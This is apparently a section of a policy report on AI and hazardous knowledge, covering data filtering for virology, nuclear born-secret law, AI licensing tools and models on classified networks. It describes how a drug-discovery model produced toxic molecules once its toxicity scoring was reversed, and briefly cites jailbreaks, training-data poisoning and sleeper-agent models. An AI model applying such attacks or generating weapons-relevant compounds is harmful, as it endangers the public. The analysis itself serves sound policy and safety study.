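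Filtering training data disadvantages people who need the knowledge for defence. A company can make an exception to a refusal for a scientist it has checked, but a model that never learned virology can't help that scientist either. *Decoding viral protein sequences by large language models* anticipates models trained on viruses that could forecast pandemic risks, but the most widely used filters remove the data such models need. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* notes that biosafety concerns and technical problems have limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology. It presents a model built specifically for viruses, so one developer's filter can also prompt others to build the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

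*Protein Set Transformer*, another model for studying viruses, is a compromise. Only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans, and its developers judged the risk of a human pandemic to be low.

Software has the same problem. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations find flaws in their own systems, including old ones that receive little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also worse at showing a defender which flaws are serious.

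Developers of hosted models can give the knowledge back to selected users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of a weakness of filtering, which is that the model can still use hazardous text supplied to it. The company would keep the hazardous material in a database and let the model read from it only when a trusted user asks. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, which confines the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users, though it must protect the complete weights from theft.

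Neither arrangement helps a vaccine laboratory that wants to run an open-weight model on its own computers, perhaps because its data are confidential. The laboratory would have to retrain the model on the missing viruses, just as an attacker would. Under the proposed data levels, it could apply to use new data that the attacker could not get, but it might then have to leave the retrained model in the research environment.

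## Weapons information that an AI works out for itself

Even if a filter keeps hazardous texts out of a model's training data, a capable model could still use harmless texts to reach a hazardous conclusion that nobody has written down. People reached conclusions about nuclear weapons this way long before language models existed.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton University, wrote a term paper on how to design an atomic bomb, using only public sources. Phillips, who described himself as a below-average physics student, argued that if he could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could, so the government needed to guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, write in *AI "Born Secret"?*, an analysis of nuclear secrecy law and AI, that the government classified Phillips's paper and made it illegal to distribute. Nobody built the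 bomb, so it is unclear whether it would have worked.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, investigated the hydrogen bomb, which is more powerful than the atomic bomb and whose design was a better-kept secret. He had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he visited nuclear weapons facilities, interviewed government employees and pieced together how the bomb works. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine, planned to publish his article in 1979, and its editors sent the Department of Energy a copy for fact-checking. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

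### The danger of combining known facts

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine's editors argued that any diligent person could find the information that the article contained. The government accepted that some of it was public, but argued that the danger lay in "the exposition of certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Warren agreed with the government and barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts until a full trial.

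Warren found that some of the article's key concepts were not public. He also reasoned that even public facts take skill to assemble, because the writer has to recognise which ones matter, ask the right questions and make good guesses. His example was G. I. Taylor, a physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

Warren did not think that the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. He worried that it would save a medium-sized country time by serving as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He noted that French physicists working on chain reactions in the late 1930s had overlooked a point that now seems elementary, and that no nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in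 1979, which by his count was 26 years after the first American one. He also weighed the irreversibility of a nuclear war against the harm of an unjustified ban, which a later court could correct.

The ban lasted six months, and the government's actions helped undermine it. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that official statements in the case had in effect confirmed Morland's design, which public sources could not have done. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to another senator about what he had worked out from public sources. A Wisconsin newspaper printed his letter in September 1979.

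The government then dropped the case. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. No higher court decided whether the ban was lawful.

### Secret from the moment of discovery

The government's case depended on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and its category of Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes information that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

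Lawyers call information of this kind "born secret" or "born classified", because no official has to classify it and officials can only release it. In *‘Born Classified’*, a newspaper column for lawyers written during the *Progressive* case, Goodale (1979) explained that under this theory the government did not have to show that it had ever classified Morland's information or that anyone had leaked it. The information only had to fit the definition, and the publisher had to have the knowledge the Act requires.

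The Act forbids people to pass Restricted Data to anyone without authorisation, but it does not forbid them to work it out. Quist points out in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US classification, that someone could therefore create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it. Passing on the data is an offence only if the person intends to injure the United States, or has reason to believe that the information will be used to injure it or to give another country an advantage. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, as in Morland's case.

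When Quist was writing, in the early 2000s, the government had sued a private party for refusing to comply only once, in the *Progressive* case. A request was usually enough. In 1950 *Scientific American* deleted several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. Under rules that the Department of Energy adopted in 1998, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy had to decide personally and in writing before the department could treat privately generated information as Restricted Data. The Secretary first made such a decision in June 2001, about a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

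### When a chatbot's answer might be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson think the same law could apply to AI. If a chatbot gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb, its developer might be communicating Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would hold the developer liable, even if the model had drawn only on public sources. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also subpoena the developer's records if they suspected that a model was disclosing nuclear secrets.

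According to one analysis, whether a model's weights could be Restricted Data depends on how people can reach the information in them. A company that hosts a model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. With an open-weight model, filtering is extremely difficult. If anyone who downloads the weights can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights, or the part that holds the secrets, might have been secret since training encoded the information. The developer could then break the law by publishing the weights, perhaps without knowing what was in them.

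This reasoning works best for a model that has memorised a secret, or something close to one, and less well for a model that knows a great deal of ordinary physics and could derive a design if asked. Phillips had that kind of ability, and the government classified his paper but left him free to study physics. If the ability to work out a secret made weights Restricted Data, the Act might prohibit the release of any sufficiently capable open-weight model. Zhang and Henderson want the government to evaluate AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through independent research, and they ask, without answering, when such a synthesis would become classified.

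They also think that developers' own warnings could count against them. Once Warren concluded that Morland's information was dangerous, he seemed to assume that the magazine had reason to believe so. A court that followed him might assume the same of an AI company that had publicly predicted nuclear risks from its models, as Anthropic did in October 2024. That would be unfortunate, because a company could then reduce its legal risk by saying less about the dangers it had found.

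No court has decided whether a model's answer or its weights can be Restricted Data, and Warren's ruling does not bind other judges. The First Amendment might also limit what the government can do. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that it probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people generate with the model, but not the model's weights. They regard classifying AI research and restricting the release of open models as prior restraint (stopping speech before it happens), which US courts are very reluctant to allow.

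Even if the law applies, enforcing it would be awkward. A Secretary of Energy could sign a written decision about one laser process, but not about thousands of chatbot answers. Models also make mistakes, and it is unclear from the definition of Restricted Data whether a wrong design counts. A company without cleared staff would have to ask the government whether an answer was secret, and a yes would suggest that the answer was also correct. Officials helped to confirm Morland's design in this way. The National Nuclear Security Administration reduces this problem by giving Anthropic only general results from its tests of Claude.

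The Act could also weaken state AI laws. It has no clause preserving state law, so Zhang and Henderson warn that it may already give the federal government exclusive control over nuclear information. They were discussing an earlier Californian bill, but their argument could also apply to the nuclear parts of SB 53, the state's current AI law. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance for developers, partly because small companies lack the informal contacts with officials that the largest ones have.

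In the end, they doubt that restricting information is the right approach. Warren's reasoning relied on the skill needed to select and combine scattered facts. If a widely available model can do that for anyone who asks, banning one article or one answer achieves much less, and the government may do better to focus on later steps, such as access to materials.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

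The born-secret rule applies only to nuclear information. In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists told Warren that other technologies might one day cause the same conflict, and gave recombinant DNA as an example. A clear case arose in chemistry in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had invited the company to a conference on how new technologies might be misused. The team decided to find out what their software could do.

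The software has a generator that proposes molecules and models that score them by predicting how they will act in the body. The generator gradually moves towards molecules with higher scores. Normally a molecule gains points for a useful effect and loses them for predicted toxicity. The team reversed the second rule, so that toxicity earned points too.

In less than six hours, on one of the company's servers, the software produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. Many of the other molecules were new, and the scoring model predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known chemical weapon.

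The team did not make any of the molecules or use software to check whether a chemist could make them. The toxicity figures were predictions, and predictions of this kind are least reliable for unfamiliar molecules. The known weapons among the results are good evidence that the scoring worked to some extent, but not that it worked for the new compounds. If one in 1,000 was as toxic as predicted, the list would contain 40 extremely poisonous substances, but nobody could tell which 40 without making and testing many candidates. A weapon also has to be practical to produce, store and spread, which the software did not score.

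The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how close anyone is to a new chemical weapon, but much stronger evidence about where the sensitive information comes from. A drug company needs to predict toxicity to avoid it, so it can't remove that knowledge from its models without making its medicines less safe. The team pointed out that they could delete the 40,000 molecules but not their knowledge of how to generate them again. No law made the list secret, and the team decided for themselves what to leave out of the published account.

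### Inferring a fact that someone removed

The drug software searched for what its users had told it to find, but a language model can sometimes infer a missing fact just from training on hints. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They gave Paris a meaningless code name and further trained a language model on the distances between the code-named city and known cities. The training statements did not name Paris or otherwise describe it. When asked, the model could still identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.

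The hints were enough because, on a flat map, one distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which is correct. Each statement alone is harmless, so a filter that checked them one at a time would keep them all. The model had combined the distances during training, and it answered without any of them in its prompt and without writing out any working.

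The team found similar results in other tasks. A model trained on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and one trained on input-output pairs could describe the mathematical function that connected them. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complex patterns. The training data was also unusually helpful, with many consistent statements about a single unknown. Someone who wanted a weapon design from the scientific literature would need a model to infer many connected facts from sources that are incomplete and sometimes wrong.

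In the later paper *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans found a sharper limit on models' ability to combine facts. They taught models invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person had married and where the spouse was born. Asked where the person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but they answered correctly if they could write out their reasoning and recall one fact after the other. A 2025 revision of the paper reported that models could also combine two facts without writing out their reasoning if one of them was ordinary knowledge from their original training.

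The limit offers little protection now, because leading models routinely write out long reasoning before they answer. It still helps developers monitor models, because a classifier can check the reasoning as well as the answer. But the reasoning may contain sensitive information even if the answer leaves it out, so developers have to protect records of the reasoning too.

A filter works less well when the remaining text implies what the developer removed. A result that follows from published physics is much easier to infer than one that depends on an experiment with a virus, which is a reason to expect filtering to work less well for nuclear knowledge than for virology. A model can also infer sensitive information by combining documents on a secret network, or nuclear plant records that are harmless individually.

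### The weaknesses in encryption

In 2026 AI companies had to decide what to do with sensitive discoveries made with their own models. The discoveries concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, rather than weapons. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic published both, and neither affected any system in use.

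More serious discoveries followed. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. According to the statement, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's newer standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

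VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported the next day that the companies and the government had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results.

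A private request to stop is much like what the government asked of the centrifuge companies in the 1960s. Cryptography has its own precedent. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wanted control over academic papers on encryption but settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent in their papers before publication. The system lasted about a decade, then collapsed as the field grew and businesses began to rely on encryption.

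Defenders of the companies find the episode encouraging. Two competitors recognised a dangerous result, reported it and kept the details to themselves, although no born-secret rule covers cryptography. They were also looking for such results, since they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. But the outcome depended on the companies' judgement and security, which outsiders cannot check. If someone made the same discovery with an open-weight model, no company would be watching, and they might tell nobody.

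The announcement also revealed to everyone, including hostile governments, that there was something to find. The companies accepted this risk because cryptography can be replaced. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and the sooner others follow, the less useful the secret will be. They also argue that other laboratories could make the same discoveries. Nobody can replace the physics of a bomb or the human nervous system, so a company whose model discovered a new weapon would have much less to gain from announcing it and would need to keep the details secret indefinitely.

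### How much a design is worth

A sceptic can reply that designs were never the main obstacle. Some of the best evidence for this comes from an experiment that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began in 1964. The laboratory paid three physicists, who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons, to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified information. They spent about three person-years on it, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible. Their work counted as secret even though they had done it themselves. If three beginners could do this in the 1960s, a chatbot that does it today adds less than it seems to.

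The reply is largely right for nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* explains that international monitoring has concentrated on the production of fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb, because the material is hard to obtain and producing it usually requires large facilities that others can detect. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because fissile material is scarce and partly because many countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. A terrorist group with an excellent design still could not build a bomb without the material.

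The reply is weaker for a government that already has laboratories and industry, which was the case that worried Warren. Quist describes how American physicists in 1940 voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The correct figure might have changed the course of their programme, although it would not have given them uranium. A model that can identify which approach has failed, and why, could save a government years of similar error.

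AI may also make fissile material easier to obtain or the work easier to hide. The proliferation article warns that language models could advise on producing fissile material and supply practical know-how that once came only from experienced staff. It notes the counterargument that states often struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, but says many already have people who can use commercial AI.

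The article represents the contest with a simple index:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

Here *P* is a state's ability to hide a weapons programme at time *t*, and *D* is everyone else's ability to detect it. The index, *P* minus *D*, starts at 20 − 50 = −30, which favours detection. The article then assumes that AI makes *P* grow quickly before levelling off, while *D* rises in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. If the index becomes positive, a hidden programme is more likely to succeed than to be caught. The starting values and growth rates are assumptions, and the article offers the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. The index can't show that fissile material is ceasing to be an obstacle, but it suggests that governments should test whether models help people make or conceal that material at least as carefully as they test whether models can describe a bomb.

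Outside nuclear weapons, the strength of the sceptic's reply depends on how hard it is to use a design once someone has it. Chemical weapons need no plutonium, and Urbina and colleagues noted that hundreds of companies worldwide make molecules to order with few checks, so the physical obstacle to obtaining a small amount of a new compound could be much lower. Producing a large amount and using it as a weapon would still be difficult. In cryptography there is hardly any physical obstacle. Anyone who stole the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding would need only computers to use them, though perhaps a great many.

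## Giving AI models civil nuclear documents

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant in the United States has to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civil regulator, that the plant will be safe. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues note in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) that when NuScale, a developer of small reactors, applied for approval, the NRC's staff had about two million pages to evaluate and spent more than 250,000 hours on the review. Microsoft, several start-ups and the US national laboratories now want language models to draft much of this paperwork. The documents these models read can describe technology that also produces material for a bomb, or buildings that an attacker might want to enter, even though nobody is asking the models about weapons.

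### What the tools read

In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, the US centre for nuclear energy research, announced that it would use a Microsoft tool to generate the safety reports that accompany permit and licence applications. The tool assembles text from existing engineering documents and does no analysis of its own, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2025). Speed had become more valuable by then because the government had set an 18-month limit for licensing commercial reactor designs, as Nuclear News reported in *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025).

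Sinha Roy and colleagues at the laboratory plan to test the tool by having it write its own version of the approved preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a test site that will host experimental reactors. In the first stage, staff will upload requirements, design documents and engineering calculations to the laboratory's own storage in Microsoft's government cloud, and the tool will retrieve passages from them as it writes. Next, the tool will query a central database that stores facts and how they relate to each other. Finally, that database will draw on the project's live design data, so the tool will work with individual pieces of information instead of whole documents.

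The start-up Everstar has demonstrated a similar tool, Gordian, which wrote a 208-page chapter of an NRC licence application in about a day. The Department of Energy estimated that a team of people would have needed four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Gordian read safety analyses for the Idaho site, DOME and a generic gas-cooled reactor, and could consult federal regulations and the NRC's document database. The demonstration used only open-source documents. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes another Department of Energy project, which would use the same database to speed up the NRC's reviews.

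Commercial users have less reason to use only public material. Microsoft's *AI for nuclear energy* reports that Aalo Atomics, a reactor developer, cut the time it spends on permitting by 92%, and that Southern Nuclear uses Microsoft's AI agents in engineering and licensing across its fleet. It does not specify which documents the tools process at either company. Westinghouse, a large reactor manufacturer, has trained a model on its own proprietary nuclear data.

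Anyone may read the regulations and the published part of the NRC's database. A company's unpublished designs for a reactor core or its cooling system are trade secrets, and US law normally controls their export. A plant's security plan is Safeguards Information. Restricted Data should rarely come up in an application for an ordinary power reactor.

### How licensing tools might spread weapons knowledge

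Sofia Guerra, an engineer, and Heidy Khlaaf, who also criticised Anthropic's nuclear classifier, wrote the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms*. Both support nuclear energy, according to AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, but they think that licensing tools could help nuclear weapons spread. Their argument has four premises:

1. Licensing tools need sensitive nuclear data.
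2. Commercial AI models, and the supply chains behind them, are insecure.
3. Once an AI company's systems hold the data, it is unclear who can get access to them.
4. States or groups that do not know how to build nuclear weapons could therefore learn.

Guerra and Khlaaf base their claim that the tools need sensitive data mainly on a 2024 presentation in which Microsoft said that historic licensing data was not enough and that generative AI "also needs real-time and project specific data". Later projects support this claim. The Idaho test depends on internal design documents. Everstar's planned next phase would use approved safety analyses that companies volunteer, and it needs a secure environment, which the demonstration did not. But Guerra and Khlaaf go too far when they call such data "nuclear secrets", because project-specific data may be nothing more than the specification of a pump.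 They also cite OpenAI's work with the national laboratories on nuclear weapons security, which may well involve secrets but is not a licensing project.

Their evidence of insecurity comes from general research on AI. It includes jailbreaks that work on many different models, the poisoning of training text collected from the web, and "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. They add that nobody can trace all the data and labour behind a commercial model, although nuclear regulation requires that kind of traceability. This is good evidence that the models have weaknesses, but none of it describes an attack on a licensing tool, and some of the weaknesses matter less there. An engineer who is already allowed to read the documents doesn't need a jailbreak to see them. A sleeper agent on a closed system could ruin a safety report, but it would need a way to send data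 out before it could leak anything. A stolen password, or a tool that shows one user another user's files, seems a likelier cause of a leak.

Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that attackers could extract training data from a model, citing a study of image generators. Language models can memorise text too, so the warning is reasonable for a model like Westinghouse's. The warning does not apply to documents that a tool only retrieves.

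The paper offers the least evidence for its claims about access to nuclear documents. It argues that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear information and that regulators have not adapted export controls to generative AI, but it gives no example of anyone obtaining nuclear documents through a generative AI tool. It also mentions that Oklo, a reactor start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has access to the government's weapons-grade plutonium. That would matter more to the spread of weapons than any licensing document, but it is unrelated to giving documents to language models.

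Guerra and Khlaaf argue that power plants and weapons require "analogous" knowledge, technology and materials. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* gives a narrower reason for controlling power-reactor technology, which is that reactors produce plutonium in their spent fuel. A state that wants the plutonium still has to separate it chemically, a process called reprocessing. Documents on reprocessing or uranium enrichment would therefore help a weapons programme more directly than a reactor's safety report.

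The argument is therefore strongest for states that already have a nuclear industry, and for tools that process documents about producing and treating fuel. Everstar's demonstration did not involve such documents, but Nuclear News reports that the Department of Energy hopes eventually to use the same design in licensing fuel fabrication plants. A reactor's safety report would do little to help a terrorist group build a bomb, though the group might find it useful for other purposes.

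### The risk of errors in safety documents

Much of *Fission for Algorithms* is about a different danger, that a mistake in a licensing document could contribute to a reactor accident. Guerra and Khlaaf cite an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly. They also cite a 2025 NASA review that found no good evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments, and research showing that people trust computer output too readily. They add that a plant's operators come to understand its risks by writing the documents, so a company that has AI write them may lose some of that understanding.

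The test score is weak evidence because it dates from 2024 and the questions tested the models' recall, whereas a licensing tool works from documents it has been given. The other points are less outdated. Gordian had difficulty distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range, a subtle error that a tired reviewer could miss. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* also bases its case on accuracy.

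A tool could leak its sources or write a dangerous error in a report. Either failure could happen without the other, so a safeguard against one may not prevent the other.

### Replies from Microsoft and the laboratory

Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory mainly emphasize human review. Nelli Babayan, who leads Microsoft's AI work for civilian federal agencies, told CDO Magazine that experts can edit any section and that the process is "ultimately human-driven". In the Idaho test, nuclear safety analysts who did not work on the original report will compare it with the tool's version. Department of Energy staff will later do a mock review of a second version, and the laboratory will consider the test successful if that version meets the department's criteria.

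Having someone check the finished report is a serious answer to the argument about reactor safety, but it doesn't address the argument about weapons, because the checker can't tell whether anyone has copied the documents behind the report. Sinha Roy and colleagues list inaccurate text, missing sources and misread technical content as potential risks of the tool, but not disclosure of the documents.

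The laboratory will keep its documents in its own isolated part of Microsoft's government cloud. Microsoft's *Azure support for export controls* describes contractual commitments to that cloud's customers to store their data in the United States and limit potential access to screened US persons. Customers can also control the encryption keys, and Microsoft's support staff have no default access to the data. These terms make it much clearer who can get access than Guerra and Khlaaf suggest.

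The terms mostly restrict Microsoft, however. The customer decides which employees can use the tool and what they can retrieve, and Microsoft makes customers wholly responsible for obeying the law. The risk also grows as the laboratory's test proceeds. Someone who steals a password in the first stage might reach one set of uploaded files, but in the last stage the tool can draw on the project's live databases. The software would then have to check permission for each piece of data. The laboratory's plan describes the live connection as a way to keep reports current and traceable, but does not discuss the added risk.

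The remaining reply is that the documents do not train the model. The Idaho design supports this, since the tool retrieves text from storage and the laboratory can swap the underlying model for another. Microsoft also tells business customers that it does not train its general models on their data without permission. But its descriptions of the licensing tool are less clear. Microsoft's 2024 presentation calls the tool "trained on historic NRC licensing data", and *AI For Permitting*, a later presentation by Lacich, refers to a "trained backend". Both may use "trained" loosely to mean retrieval, and historic licensing documents are largely public anyway. Microsoft could remove the doubt by stating in the project's documents what happens to uploaded files.

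The laboratory's announcement and test plan do not directly answer the claim that licensing tools could spread weapons knowledge, and neither do Microsoft's accounts of its tools. The announcement came out four months before *Fission for Algorithms* made that claim.

### Export rules for a model in the cloud

Part 810, a Department of Energy regulation, controls the transfer of unclassified nuclear technology to foreigners. It covers areas including reactors, fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing, but not published information or fundamental research. As under other US export rules, giving a foreign employee in the United States access to the technology can count as an export, whether the access is physical or electronic.

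Suppose a US company puts its unpublished reactor designs into a licensing tool, and three engineers in its American office ask the same question. The first is a US citizen, so Part 810 does not apply. The second is French, and France is on the government's list of countries to which such transfers are generally allowed, so the tool may answer, but the company has to file a report. The third is Chinese, so the company would normally need specific permission from the Secretary of Energy before the tool could answer. If the question were about enrichment or reprocessing, the company would need that permission for the French engineer too.

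The tool therefore has to check each user's nationality against each document's subject before retrieving anything. It also has to keep up with rule changes. The government added Thailand to the list in May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

Other people may be able to read data stored in the cloud. Under US rules for most commercial and military technology, sending or storing unclassified data is not an export if the data stay encrypted from sender to recipient and the sender meets certain other conditions. Microsoft's guidance describes no such exemption in Part 810. An exemption might not help much, because a language model normally has to work on decrypted text. A company that uses AI on controlled nuclear data therefore depends on restricting who operates the computers, which the government cloud offers.

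What the tool writes may also be controlled. The Department of Energy warns that an unpublished analysis of public information can fall under Part 810 even when the information does not. A tool that has read only public NRC documents could therefore produce a report that the company is not allowed to show to some of its own engineers. The reasoning resembles the government's case against Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, although the report would be restricted rather than secret.

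The department's answers do not mention AI, so it is unclear how the rules apply when a company trains a model on controlled designs. If a foreign customer can get the designs by asking the model, giving that customer access to it looks much like handing over the documents. A company that is unsure can ask the department for an advisory opinion, which normally takes up to 30 days.

### Documents that would help a thief or saboteur

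Export rules and *Fission for Algorithms* both focus on knowledge that could help a country build weapons. The nuclear security experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum saw access to nuclear material as an attacker's main obstacle and worried more about theft and sabotage. Nuclear sites protect their material partly by restricting information about their layout, transport schedules and security systems, which makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target and make a plan.

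The experts' conclusion does not refute Guerra and Khlaaf. The Forum's workshops did not cover weapons development or the AI systems that nuclear facilities use, and considered malicious people in general, whereas *Fission for Algorithms* is largely about states. A state can produce its own material, and documents on enrichment could help it do so. The Forum also has an interest in the matter, since it represents AI companies and paid for the workshops, as VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) acknowledges. VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna that helped to run the workshops, describes its research as independent. Its report concluded that the nuclear security community would bear most of the responsibility for reducing the risks, which suits AI developers.

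Still, the experts' view changes which files a company should worry about most when it sets up a licensing tool.

| Documents | Who could misuse them | Main legal protection | Care needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations and published applications | Someone who combines many of them | None | Little for any one document |
| Unpublished reactor designs | A state developing its own reactors | Part 810 | High |
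| Detailed accident analyses | A saboteur | Depends on the contents | High |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | A state that wants material for a bomb | Part 810, with specific permission for every country; some is secret | Very high |
| Security plans, restricted layouts and transport schedules | A thief or saboteur | Safeguards Information and similar rules | Highest |

Part 810 is a poor guide to the last row. It generally excludes the transport and storage of spent fuel. It also does not restrict what US citizens may read, so a licensing tool could follow the export rules perfectly and still show a delivery schedule to a citizen who works at the plant and is planning a theft.

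Accident analyses are the hardest to categorize. They have to explain which failures could release radiation, and the Idaho and Everstar projects want AI to read and write them. Outside critics also need them to judge whether a plant is safe. The Forum points out that this openness carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them themselves. A model can now combine thousands of pages quickly, so a regulator may have to consider what documents reveal together as well as individually.

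Security plans are easier to deal with. A full application for a power plant has to include one, but the company's security staff can write it without AI and keep it out of the database that the licensing tool searches.

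## AI models on classified military networks

Defence agencies let AI models handle secrets and restrict who can use the models, a different strategy from that of public chatbot makers. They do this because an intelligence analyst or weapons engineer who wants AI to help with secret work has to give it secret information. A company, by contrast, can keep a nuclear plant's security plan out of its licensing tool because the tool doesn't need it.

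### Bringing the model to the secrets

Questions typed into a public chatbot go to the company's servers. A defence agency can't send secrets there, so the company supplies a copy of the model, and a cloud provider runs it on a government network with no connection to the public internet. The questions, documents and answers stay on that network.

The US military got Claude through a 2024 deal, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, and Amazon Web Services operated the secure software and the cloud. Until early 2026, Claude was one of very few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks. The National Nuclear Security Administration also tested Claude in an isolated cloud.

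In January 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its reasoning models would run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US laboratories that design nuclear weapons, would share Venado, which Los Alamos planned to move to a classified network. A laboratory that runs a model on its own computer holds the model's weights as well as secret documents, and has to protect both.

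In May 2026 the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the approval covers networks for secret data and for more sensitive data, though some of the companies were still finalising their contracts.

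Isolating a model on a classified network addresses much of the critics' case. Outsiders can't reach the model to try jailbreaks, and its users have clearances and may go to prison if they disclose what they read. But isolation also removes a safeguard, because the company that made the model normally can't see how it is used there. Anthropic found the missile programme in Yemen by investigating activity on its own service. On a classified network, the government has to do that investigating.

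OpenAI negotiated an exception, described in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), under which the military reaches its models only through the cloud and OpenAI runs the safety systems, including classifiers that it can update. Engineers and safety researchers with clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI wants these arrangements to enforce its bans on using the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions.

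None of the three limits covers an officer seeing another unit's secrets. A classifier could check for that only if it had access to a record of what each user is allowed to read, and the military holds that information. OpenAI's involvement also means that more people could see secrets, although the additional people have clearances.

### The replacement of Claude

Anthropic lost its place on these networks over its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models by 10 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael as saying that work on Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform the military uses to analyse intelligence, had moved months earlier. Its users now had models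 from OpenAI and xAI.

According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on a BBC report, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, but this took longer than it had planned because Claude was built into several systems.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model. Using several models makes the Pentagon less vulnerable to a dispute with one supplier, but each supplier's software needs its own security checks, and a weakness in any of the software could expose documents.

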